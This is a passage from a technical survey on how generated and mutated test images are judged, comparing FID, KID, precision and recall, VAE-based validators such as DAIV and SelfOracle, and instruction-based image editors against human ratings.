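One fix is to replace the single number with two. *Precision* is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and *recall* is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. To measure precision, the program draws a ball around each real image's embedding, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as close if its embedding falls inside any of these balls. Recall is computed the same way with the two sets swapped.

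In a simplified example, each image has one number, and the real images are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A set spread evenly from 3 to 7 has 100% precision but only 40% recall, which shows its lack of variety. A set spread evenly from 2 to 12 has 80% for both. Calculating precision also involves deciding whether each image falls within the range of the real ones, so a tester can look up those that fall outside. However, these include unusual but fair images as well as unreadable ones.

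Another repair changes the distance. *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) uses a function k that measures the similarity of two embeddings, and compares average similarities within and between the real images x and the generated images y:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the result is 0. The formula doesn't assume normal distributions. If the program leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, the estimate is correct on average even for small sets, although a single result from 100 images can be far off.

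The last fix is to replace Inception-v3. For example, researchers can apply the Fréchet formula to DINOv2 embeddings, or use CMMD, which applies a kernel distance to CLIP embeddings. None of these fixes removes the dependence on the reference set. When Lee and Pak repeated their analysis with KID and with DINOv2 embeddings, the relationship between the score and image quality still changed with the reference set.

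### How the scores compare with people

Stein and colleagues ran the largest human study of these scores. They took 41 generators, each trained on one of four data sets, and generated 100,000 images with each. More than 1,000 paid participants then saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training data, and judged whether it was real or fake, giving 207,000 answers in total. The share of wrong answers, the *human error rate*, is higher for generators that make more realistic images.

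Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four data sets, but GANs often had the better FID. Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety didn't explain this discrepancy. They also looked at people's errors on real images, each judged by about 13 people, and found no sign that people mistake rare images for fake ones. People can thus accept an unusual image as real, which is an advantage over FID when the test images are meant to be unusual.

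*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) contains a newer comparison based on this benchmark. The table shows the correlation between some of the scores and the human error rate across 7 to 13 generators per data set. The correlation should be near −1 for a useful distance and near 1 for a useful precision score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
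|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| KID | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| CMMD | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| Precision, DINOv2 | −0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Recall, DINOv2 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

On ImageNet, the generators that fooled people more tended to have worse FIDs. KID has the same problem, so it comes mainly from the Inception-v3 features that both metrics use. Using DINOv2 instead fixes this for ImageNet and bedrooms but not for faces. *Anomaly Score* (2023) also reports a comparison in which Inception-v3 did better than DINOv2, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.54 respectively. Such differences may be due to chance. With only nine face generators, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.87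 to 0.25 (using the Fisher transformation).

The correlation also depends on the kernel. When Ristori and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with the DINOv2 embeddings, it strengthened to −0.79 for faces but weakened to −0.46 for ImageNet. Precision and recall don't cleanly separate realism from variety either. On CIFAR-10, the more realistic generators had lower precision, and recall, which should measure variety, had an almost perfect positive correlation with realism.

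Ristori and colleagues propose a score that combines a classifier's accuracy at telling one generator's images from real ones with the strength of the visual evidence the classifier uses. The score's correlation with the human error rate was statistically significant on all four data sets, ranging from −0.69 to −0.96. Neither FID nor the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings was significant on all four. A second score of theirs was, but it requires images from several other generators trained on the same data. Training the classifier takes 45,000 generated images, however, and the power-grid company's whole test set had only 7,623.

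These figures all describe images that a generator made from scratch, and participants judged only whether they looked real. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) reports more favourable evidence for whole-set scores on altered images. It uses a public collection of distorted photographs with about 1.13 million human judgements, sorted into 116 groups by type of distortion, such as blur, noise and GAN artefacts. A variant of FID, computed once per group against the undistorted photographs, had a correlation of 0.695 with the average human rating, so it accounts for about half of the variance between groups. A tester could reasonably use such a score to decide which mutations people should inspect first.

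## Validity checkers built from the training data

Set-level scores compare a collection of images with real ones but don't identify the bad images in it. An automated validator is a program that accepts or rejects each mutated image. It can learn what ordinary images look like from the training data of the system under test, then reject images that differ too much from them. This requires neither the seed image nor human labels. Two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder. Riccio and Tonella compared both validators' decisions with human judgments.

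### How a variational autoencoder flags unfamiliar images

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. The vector is usually much shorter than the list of pixels, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images to rebuild them, for example that MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background.

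In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each entry j of the latent vector. A random draw from each of these normal distributions gives the vector that the decoder receives. Training minimises

reconstruction error + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The second part is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. It pulls the vectors of all training images towards the same region, so a random point in that region is likely to decode to a plausible image. Generators such as Sinvad depend on this.

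Validators use the VAE's reconstruction error. The VAE has only learned to rebuild its training images, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. A large error therefore suggests that an image lies outside the *training distribution*, the population the training images represent.

In an invented example, a VAE rebuilds an ordinary MNIST digit with 40 of its 784 pixels off by 60, which gives a mean squared error of 184. A mutation then brightens every pixel by 50. If the VAE has seen only black backgrounds and returns the digit on black, the error rises to about 2,500, nearly 14 times as large, even though people can still read the digit easily. A 3 that a mutation has turned into a clean 8 would have as small an error as any other 8, despite its wrong label, because the error measures how familiar the image is.

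Real images can be unfamiliar too. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) passed an unusual handwritten 7 through VAEs with very small latent spaces, which reconstructed it as a 3, a 4 or a 9. A validator based on one of these VAEs could well reject the genuine 7.

### DAIV: a threshold from foreign images

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) proposed the validator now known as DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They call an image valid if it follows the training distribution, whether or not people can read it.

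DAIV's decoder outputs a mean μ̂ᵢ and a standard deviation σ̂ᵢ for each pixel i. The validator then computes how probable the actual pixel values xᵢ are:

log R = −Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² / (2σ̂ᵢ²) + log σ̂ᵢ ] + constant

For a pixel that is off by 30, the first term is 18 if σ̂ᵢ is 5, but only 0.5 if σ̂ᵢ is 30. The second term is larger when σ̂ᵢ is 30, but only by 1.8. DAIV can therefore give little weight to errors where training images vary, such as the edges of strokes, and heavy weight to small deviations where the images hardly vary, such as the background.

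To set the threshold, the tester needs an *anomaly set*, a collection of images with the same dimensions but unrelated content. Dola and colleagues used FashionMNIST clothing images as the anomaly set for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs as the set for house numbers. They computed R for the real and the anomalous images, tried a range of thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both kinds of error are rare. The resulting validator for digits rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. The one for house numbers rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

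These low error rates are little evidence of how well the checkers judge mutated images. A digit and a shirt look so different that many thresholds can separate them, and testing on clothes doesn't show where a distorted digit stops being readable.

Dola and colleagues built a second validator from PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes an image's probability directly, and set its threshold in the same way. It separated digits from clothes slightly better than the VAE did, with error rates of 0.1% and 0.6%. But the two validators disagreed about digits from DLFuzz, a tool that adds faint noise to seeds. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of the digits generated for three of the four classifiers under test and less than 1% of those for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected every digit for all four. When Riccio and Tonella later showed DLFuzz digits to people, the two workers agreed that 99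 of 100 were valid and disagreed about the other.

Some generative models assign a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images like it. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can do this with images of house numbers. They chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on these datasets don't have the problem, so the error rates they report may be too low for other data.

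They also built R into a test generator, so that it would search for images that both cause errors and are likely under the VAE. The modified generator produced more than five times as many valid digits as the original. However, they used the same VAE to measure validity, so the result shows only that the search can find images that pass that VAE's check.

### SelfOracle: a threshold from a false-alarm rate

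*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a warning system for self-driving cars. SelfOracle monitors the camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error suggests that the car is in conditions its training data did not cover. In 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of the collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

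The reconstruction error is the MSE between the image and its reconstruction over all pixels and colour channels. Stocco and colleagues assume that the difference at each pixel is roughly normally distributed around zero. If these differences were independent and varied equally, the sum of their squares would follow a chi-squared distribution. Because some pixels vary more than others, the tool instead fits a more flexible *Gamma distribution*, a skewed curve for positive numbers with two adjustable parameters, to the errors on ordinary images. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is set so that the area under the curve above θ equals ε.

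Suppose the fitted curve has a mean of 100 and the area under it beyond θ is (1 + θ/50) · exp(−θ/50). A false-alarm rate of 1% then gives a threshold of 332, and a rate of 0.01% gives a threshold of 588.

This method needs no anomaly set, but ε controls only how often the validator rejects images like those in the training data. It doesn't limit how many unreadable images get through, because the calculation doesn't include any. At very low rates, the threshold also depends heavily on the assumed curve, because so few training images should lie beyond the threshold. At 0.01%, that is only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

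SelfOracle's original purpose also conflicts with its use as a validator. The unexpected conditions in the simulations were rain, snow and darkness. In one example, the error crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road. If a person can still see the road in such an image, it is a valid test that has exposed a dangerous failure, but a validator with the same threshold would discard it.

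### Two validators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella tested both validators on images from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DeepXplore brightens, darkens or partly covers the seed image, and DLFuzz adds noise to it. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model. Sinvad changes the model's latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of its first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. Riccio and Tonella found no similar way to describe complex photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet experiment.

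Each generator made 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet images, all of which caused a classifier to fail. Every digit started from a 5 and every ImageNet image from a pizza. The researchers trained the VAEs on the same data as the classifiers. For DAIV's anomaly sets, they reused clothing images and CIFAR-10 and added celebrity portraits for ImageNet. They set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%.

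The 220 crowd workers answered 110 surveys, so two people judged each image. They agreed on the validity of 914 of the 1,080 images. The table shows the share of these 914 images that both workers considered valid, and the share of the valid images that had kept the seed's label.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
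|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Only 9% of the valid house-number images from Sinvad and DeepJanus still showed a 5. Even DLFuzz, which adds only faint noise, preserved the label in only half of its valid house-number images. Such noise can hardly turn a clear 5 into another digit, so some of the seeds were probably hard to read from the start.

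Neither validator checks the label. SelfOracle accepted all 67 of Sinvad's valid house numbers, but only six of them were still a 5.

Riccio and Tonella report that the two checkers match people's judgments of validity well, with an average accuracy of 78% across three data sets. DAIV scored 67%, 70% and 87% on the three sets, and SelfOracle scored 83%, 76% and 87%. The next table, calculated from their published counts, separates the images that people rejected from those they accepted.

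| Images | People rejected | DAIV also rejected | SelfOracle also rejected | People accepted | DAIV rejected anyway | SelfOracle rejected anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 30 | 30 | 29 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| House numbers, DeepXplore | 16 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 31 | 1 |
| House numbers, other generators | 24 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 1 | 0 |
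| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 95 | 40 | 29 | 819 | 216 | 107 |

People rejected 95 images, of which DAIV also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these shared rejections came from the DeepJanus house numbers, where DAIV rejected all 76 images and SelfOracle rejected 75, accepting one that people had rejected. A checker that rejected every image would have scored at least as well on this set.

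SelfOracle accepted all 65 of the other images that people rejected. DAIV rejected ten of them, all house numbers from DeepXplore. But among the DeepXplore house numbers, it rejected 63% of the invalid images and 60% of the valid ones, so it did little better than rejecting images at random.

These failures are hard to see from accuracy alone because most of the images were valid. A program that accepted everything would be right on 819 of the 914 images, or 89.6%, while DAIV was right on 70.4% and SelfOracle on 81.1%. On ImageNet, where both validators accepted everything, they scored 100% for the two generators whose images people never rejected and 60% for Sinvad. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle across all images.

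These validators would have helped a tester very little. Without a filter, 10.4% of the images were invalid, compared with 8.4% of the images that DAIV accepted and 8.5% of those that SelfOracle accepted. DAIV also discarded 216 valid images, and SelfOracle discarded 107.

The exact totals depend on the mix of generators, and the published tables give different results for DLFuzz's digits. SelfOracle accepted 85% of them in one table and at least 99 of 100 in the other. If the lower figure is correct, SelfOracle did slightly worse than calculated here.

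### Readable images rejected, incoherent ones accepted

Most of the wrongly rejected images were readable digits with an unfamiliar background or style. DeepXplore and DLFuzz often left MNIST digits on a background that was not completely black, which never occurs in the training data. DAIV rejected 65 of DeepXplore's 75 valid digits, and SelfOracle rejected 60. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, although SelfOracle accepted them all. One possible reason is that DAIV's decoder predicts almost no variation in the black background, so even faint noise there makes an image look very improbable. Another is that DAIV's threshold was stricter.

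DeepJanus caused a similar problem with house numbers by drawing them in black and white while keeping the outlines of the digits. The VAEs had been trained on colour photographs of house fronts, so they reconstructed these images poorly, but people could still read 46 of them.

The choice of anomaly set can also lead to wrong rejections. Riccio and Tonella found that DAIV rated about half of DeepXplore's house-number images as more likely to belong to CIFAR-10, its anomaly set. SelfOracle, which has no anomaly set, accepted 99% of them.

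The opposite error, accepting images that people reject, was clearest on ImageNet. People agreed on ten Sinvad images and rejected four of them, but both validators accepted those four. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. ImageNet contains such a variety of edges, textures and colours that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost any image from these low-level features, even if the image as a whole makes no sense. The celebrity portraits were little help to DAIV, because the VAE could rebuild many of them too, and no threshold separated them well from the ImageNet photographs.

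A VAE that reconstructs ordinary photographs badly could cause the same error, because the threshold would have to be high enough to accept them. This may have contributed here. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier recognised 67.4% of small ImageNet photographs, but only 32.6% after a simple VAE had reconstructed them. With a much deeper VAE, it recognised 59.5%.

The validators made both errors on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, rejecting most of the readable ones and accepting all 18 that people had rejected. DeepXplore turned some seeds almost completely white or black. A VAE that has learned to draw black backgrounds can easily rebuild an almost black image, which may explain why the validators accepted some of the 18.

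Riccio and Tonella suggest adding slightly noisy images to the training data, which should make the validators reject fewer readable digits. They also suggest adding information about meaning, possibly collected from people. Such a validator can still use reconstruction error, for example as one of thirteen features in a classifier trained on human labels.

### More favourable findings

Kang and colleagues, who developed Sinvad, claim that the images a VAE can generate align well with what people consider realistic. This seems to contradict Riccio and Tonella's results, but the two studies measured different things.

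Kang and colleagues started from 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters. For each seed, they used Sinvad to find an image on the border between two of a classifier's classes, such as 7 and 9. They also made two images on the same border with attacks that alter pixels directly. About 300 people per data set then rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, from 1 to 5. From these ratings, the researchers calculated

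confusion = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

An image that is clearly a 7, with ratings of 5 and 1, scores 1, while an image halfway between 7 and 9, with two ratings of 3, scores 5. The researchers reasoned that a search through raw pixels can fool a classifier with noise that people ignore, whereas a search limited to realistic images has to find one that is truly ambiguous. Consistent with this, Sinvad's image was the most confusing in 55% of the comparisons for digits and 58% for letters, when compared with the real image and the images from the two attacks.

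An image of pure noise would also get a confusion score of 5, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. The researchers therefore also calculated the sum of the two ratings. For digits, the average sum was 6.12 for Sinvad and 6.24 for real images, so most of Sinvad's images can't have been noise. But the average could be this high even if a minority of the images were bad. If 80 of 100 images had a sum of 7 and the other 20 were noise with a sum of 2, the average would be 6. One of the pixel attacks also averaged 6.24, so this measure doesn't show that Sinvad's images are more acceptable than those from a pixel search.

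The findings are compatible with those of Riccio and Tonella. Their workers judged all of Sinvad's digits valid, but only 58% had kept their label, as one would expect of images halfway between two digits. An ambiguous digit is useful for finding where a classifier's prediction changes, but it has no clear correct label.

The experiment also doesn't show that a VAE makes a good validator. Even if people can read nearly every image a VAE generates, there may be many readable images it would never generate, and a validator based on it would wrongly reject those. DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers are an example. Riccio and Tonella's incoherent ImageNet images don't contradict the claim, because they ran Sinvad with a GAN instead of a VAE for ImageNet, and Kang and colleagues asked people only about handwritten characters.

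*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports a validity rate above 89% "according to automated and human validators". The XMutant tool represents digits as curves, as DeepJanus does. DeepJanus picks which control point to move at random, while XMutant uses a map of the pixels that most influence the classifier.

The 89% figure in their detailed results is a lower limit for film reviews, not images. XMutant had reworded the reviews, and ChatGPT judged them. For MNIST digits, SelfOracle accepted about 95% of the misclassified images. Ten people judged roughly 90% of them valid, and about 70% still had the right label. The researchers say the human and automated results differ.

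They interpret the 95% acceptance rate as a sign that XMutant's digits resemble real ones, because SelfOracle would also accept 95% of real digits at the threshold they describe. That implies a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the paper gives it as 0.05%. If the rate was 0.05%, SelfOracle rejected XMutant's digits about a hundred times as often as it should reject real ones.

SelfOracle and people can also accept similar shares of the images but disagree about which ones to accept. If SelfOracle rejected 10 of 200 images and people rejected 20, the two sets of rejected images could have none in common. In Riccio and Tonella's data, SelfOracle accepted 85% of the images and people accepted 90%, but only 29 images were rejected by both.

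SelfOracle may still be useful for comparing generators that draw images in the same style. It accepted fewer of DeepJanus's digits as the random changes accumulated, and people also rated these digits lower than XMutant's, with their ratings trending downward. Riccio and Tonella's workers, by contrast, had accepted every DeepJanus digit on which they agreed. Those workers may have seen digits with fewer accumulated changes. Riccio and Tonella's result also excludes images on which the two workers disagreed, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged all ten people's answers.

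## An experiment that applied ratings and metrics to the same edited images

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with people on a single question, whether an image was valid. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *How do LLMs Support Deep Learning Testing?*, made a broader comparison. They asked people to score edited images for alignment, faithfulness and validity, and then computed pixel-level, embedding-level and set-level metrics on the output of the same editors. (This is an earlier title of *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, which came out in a journal in May 2026. The figures below are from the 2024 version.)

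The study covers ten mutations. Six of them also have a traditional implementation, which is either a formula or a generative network built for the purpose. These six raise the contrast, rotate the image by 180 degrees, repaint it in the style of Van Gogh, add snow to general photographs, add snow to driving scenes, and close a person's eyes. The other four work only through written instructions. They change the background to a library, dress a dog in clothes, make its legs bionic, and put glasses on it. Four editors and the traditional methods produced 2,300 mutated images from 50 seeds per mutation.

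### Two ways to edit from an instruction

One of the four editors was InstructPix2Pix, which the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls the first to learn editing from human instructions. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (*InstructPix2Pix*, 2022) had no large collection of before-and-after images to train it on, so they generated one. They wrote an editing instruction and a new caption for each of 700 image captions. For example, "make it afternoon" changes "Misty Morning" to "Misty Afternoon". They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to generate more than 450,000 others.

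Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turned each pair of captions into a pair of images. Even very similar captions can produce quite different images, so Brooks and colleagues used a technique that shares part of the generation process between the two. They made 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, varied the amount of sharing at random, and filtered the results with CLIP. For images x and y with captions a and b, the filter computes

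cos(E(y) − E(x), T(b) − T(a)),

where E and T are CLIP's image and text networks. The score is high if the image changed in the same direction as the caption.

InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model trained on these pairs. At each step it predicts the noise e in the unfinished image, and the program combines three such predictions:

e(∅, ∅) + s₁ · [e(seed, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s₂ · [e(seed, instruction) − e(seed, ∅)]

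The symbol ∅ marks an input left blank. A larger s₁ keeps the result closer to the seed, and a larger s₂ makes it follow the instruction more strongly. A tester can therefore trade alignment for faithfulness by adjusting s₁ and s₂, so any rating of the editor also depends on these settings.

The other three editors used LLaVA, CogVLM and GPT-4V, which are language models that accept images. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4V directly for an edited image, it failed in every case they tried, either making an entirely new picture or replying that it couldn't do the task. They then had each language model describe how the seed would look after the mutation, and passed the description and the seed to a diffusion model. The "GPT-4V" results therefore depend on both GPT-4V's description and another developer's diffusion model. The three editors share the diffusion step, which may be why their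 scores are so similar.

### The raters and their scores

The raters were 20 doctoral students with experience in software testing and vision systems. After a 30-minute lesson with examples of successful and failed edits, each student rated one mutation. The students saw pairs in random order, each showing a seed next to one mutated version, and scored the three properties from 0 to 5. Rating 200 or 250 pairs took about two hours, roughly half a minute per pair. Two students rated each mutation, so each average in the table is based on 100 scores. The three numbers in each cell are alignment, faithfulness and validity.

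| Mutation | LLaVA | CogVLM | GPT-4V | InstructPix2Pix | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.8 / 3.0 / 4.0 | 0.6 / 2.7 / 3.6 | 0.7 / 3.0 / 4.0 | 1.2 / 4.9 / 4.9 | 4.9 / 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Rotation | 0.0 / 3.6 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 3.5 / 4.3 | 0.1 / 3.7 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 0.9 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Van Gogh style | 3.2 / 3.3 / 4.1 | 3.1 / 3.0 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 3.3 / 3.9 | 2.5 / 4.2 / 4.1 | 1.7 / 4.6 / 4.4 |
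| Snow, general | 2.3 / 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 2.3 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 2.7 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 4.6 / 4.8 | 0.1 / 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Snow, driving | 4.3 / 2.0 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.0 / 2.7 | 3.8 / 2.1 / 2.9 | 0.1 / 5.0 / 4.9 | 4.2 / 0.2 / 2.5 |
| Closed eyes | 1.3 / 3.3 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 3.0 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 3.0 / 2.5 | 0.1 / 3.3 / 3.6 | 4.1 / 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Library background | 1.3 / 2.9 / 3.1 | 1.1 / 2.8 / 2.9 | 1.3 / 3.0 / 3.1 | 2.6 / 3.0 / 2.6 | – |
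| Clothes | 1.9 / 3.0 / 3.3 | 1.4 / 2.5 / 3.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 3.3 | 0.7 / 4.2 / 4.2 | – |
| Bionic legs | 1.8 / 3.0 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 3.6 | 2.1 / 3.1 / 3.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 / 4.5 | – |
| Glasses | 3.8 / 3.5 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 3.3 / 4.0 | 3.2 / 3.5 / 4.5 | 4.2 / 4.3 / 4.2 | – |

The driving scenes show why a single score is not enough. InstructPix2Pix mostly returned them without snow, and people gave it 5.0 for faithfulness and 4.9 for validity but 0.1 for alignment. The traditional method added the snow (4.2 for alignment) but ruined nearly everything else (0.2 for faithfulness). LLaVA added snow and preserved some of the scene. Averaging the three properties puts InstructPix2Pix first with 3.3, ahead of LLaVA with 3.0 and the traditional method with 2.3, even though InstructPix2Pix changed almost nothing. An unaltered seed would also average 3.3, since it would ideally score 0 for alignment and 5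 for each of the other two properties. The lowest scores are 0.1 for InstructPix2Pix, 2.0 for LLaVA and 0.2 for the traditional method, so a tester who compared those instead would choose LLaVA.

Wang and colleagues suggest that InstructPix2Pix lacked training examples for weather. Brooks and colleagues, however, list changes of season and weather among its successful edits, though they were describing selected results. A lower s₁ might also have produced more snow, so the score of 0.1 may not be a fixed limit of the editor.

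For the library background, the three description-based editors probably did alter the seed images, but not in the way the instruction asked. Wang and colleagues say these editors tended to leave the seed unedited, citing their relatively high faithfulness and validity scores. However, those scores are only about 3, and an unedited seed should get 5.

All four editors failed to rotate images. The description-based ones kept the image upright, while InstructPix2Pix produced meaningless pictures. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged its image generator. The training data may also have contributed, because two captions seldom describe the same scene both upright and upside down.

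### Metrics with a correct result to compare against

A formula gives the exact correct result for contrast and rotation, so Wang and colleagues could compare each editor's image with the one produced by traditional transformation. For contrast, the mean squared error (MSE) was 2,533 for InstructPix2Pix, 3,035 for GPT-4V, 3,040 for LLaVA and 3,113 for CogVLM. The human alignment scores give the same order, except that LLaVA and GPT-4V are swapped. The MSE between the unedited seeds and the correct results was 1,167. Returning the seed unchanged would therefore have produced less than half the error of the best editor, so all four editors failed by this metric as well as in the human ratings.

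For rotation, SSIM (where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.175 and 0.178 for the description-based editors and 0.134 for InstructPix2Pix. Here too, the low scores correctly indicate that none of the editors rotated the image. But the small gap between 0.134 and 0.175 hardly reflects how different the images were. People rated the description-based editors' recognisable photographs above 4 for validity and InstructPix2Pix's meaningless pictures 0.9.

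No formula can edit a portrait to close the person's eyes, but the eyes are in the same region in every portrait. Wang and colleagues therefore masked that region and computed the MSE over the remaining pixels to measure faithfulness.

| Editor | MSE outside the eyes | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 18 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4V | 18 | 3.0 |
| CogVLM | 85 | 3.0 |
| Traditional | 201 | 4.4 |
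| InstructPix2Pix | 1,015 | 3.3 |

People gave the best score to the traditional method, which by this measure changed the rest of the face eleven times as much as LLaVA did. It also moved the muscles around the eyes, as happens when a person really closes their eyes. LLaVA and GPT-4V usually pasted in new, open eyes that looked unnatural.

The raters may be partly responsible for this disagreement. Faithfulness concerns whether an edit preserves what it should not change, and LLaVA preserved almost all of it. Wang and colleagues think the unnatural eyes lowered the faithfulness scores, which would mean the raters did not judge the properties entirely separately. The metric is also flawed because it counts a moved muscle as damage even when the edit requires the movement. A tester could mask a larger region around the eyes to avoid this, but would then miss real damage inside that region.

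### Style and content

Wang and colleagues used a *style loss* to measure alignment for the Van Gogh style and the two kinds of snow. A trained network extracts style features from the mutated image and from a set of examples, such as photographs taken on snowy days, and the loss is the difference between the two sets of features. To measure faithfulness, they used a *content loss*, which compares the content features of the mutated image with those of its seed. Lower values are better for both losses.

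| | LLaVA | CogVLM | GPT-4V | InstructPix2Pix | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style loss, Van Gogh (× 10⁻⁴) | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| Style loss, general snow (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.12 | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Style loss, driving snow (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Content loss, Van Gogh | 8.96 | 8.90 | 8.25 | 4.92 | 3.02 |
| Content loss, general snow | 8.21 | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.43 | 2.97 |
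| Content loss, driving snow | 4.18 | 3.90 | 4.12 | 1.03 | 3.74 |

In all three rows, the method with the best style loss is the one people rated lowest for alignment. This is a worse result than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the style loss cannot clearly distinguish the methods. For general snow, the traditional method had by far the lowest loss and an alignment score of 0.1. The rank correlation between style loss and human alignment (calculated so that 1 means agreement) is −0.8 for Van Gogh, −0.9 for general snow and −0.15 for driving snow. One possible reason is that an untouched photograph already has much of the texture of a photograph taken in snow, while a diffusion model that redraws the whole image loses some of it.

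The content loss did better. For Van Gogh and general snow, it separated InstructPix2Pix and the traditional method from the other three, as people did. In driving scenes, the traditional method had the second-best content loss, 3.74, but the worst human score for faithfulness in the whole study, so a tester who relied on the content loss would have kept those images.

### Two set-level scores against the same ratings

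Wang and colleagues assessed validity with the Inception Score, where higher is better, and FID, where lower is better. They also reported precision, the share of images that lie close to real ones. The table lists these figures beside human validity scores, which are averages calculated from the ratings above. The four text-only edits come first, followed by the Van Gogh style and the two kinds of snow.

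| Edits | Editor | Validity, people | Inception Score | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | InstructPix2Pix | 3.88 | 23.93 | 93.95 | 0.58 |
| | GPT-4V | 3.68 | 14.82 | 88.67 | 0.53 |
| | LLaVA | 3.60 | 14.51 | 88.09 | 0.58 |
| | CogVLM | 3.43 | 13.71 | 89.65 | 0.60 |
| Style and snow | InstructPix2Pix | 4.60 | 20.17 | 127.95 | 0.35 |
| | Traditional | 3.80 | 19.84 | 124.51 | 0.46 |
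| | LLaVA | 3.63 | 18.26 | 120.49 | 0.33 |
| | GPT-4V | 3.53 | 17.61 | 123.70 | 0.39 |
| | CogVLM | 3.40 | 17.11 | 124.30 | 0.34 |

For the text-only edits, the Inception Score ranks the four editors in the same order as people do. FID ranks last the editor that people rated highest, and its rank correlation with the ratings is −0.4, where 1 means agreement. Wang and colleagues conclude that only the Inception Score can distinguish these editors, and that its results fit the human ratings, which put InstructPix2Pix far ahead on validity for clothes and legs.

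That finding applies to two of the four edits. InstructPix2Pix had the lowest validity of all on the library background, and it ranked below GPT-4V and LLaVA on glasses. The size of its lead over GPT-4V also differs between the metric and the ratings. Its Inception Score is 61% higher, but its average human score is only 0.2 points higher.

The experiment also compared only four editors. A score unrelated to validity would match the human ranking of four editors by chance once in 24 tries, and at least one of four such scores would match it 16% of the time. The human ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-4V leads LLaVA by only 0.08 points. If the two swapped places, the Inception Score's correlation would fall to 0.8 and FID's would rise to −0.2. FID's correlation with the human ranking is negative only because of InstructPix2Pix, and is 0.5 for the other three editors.

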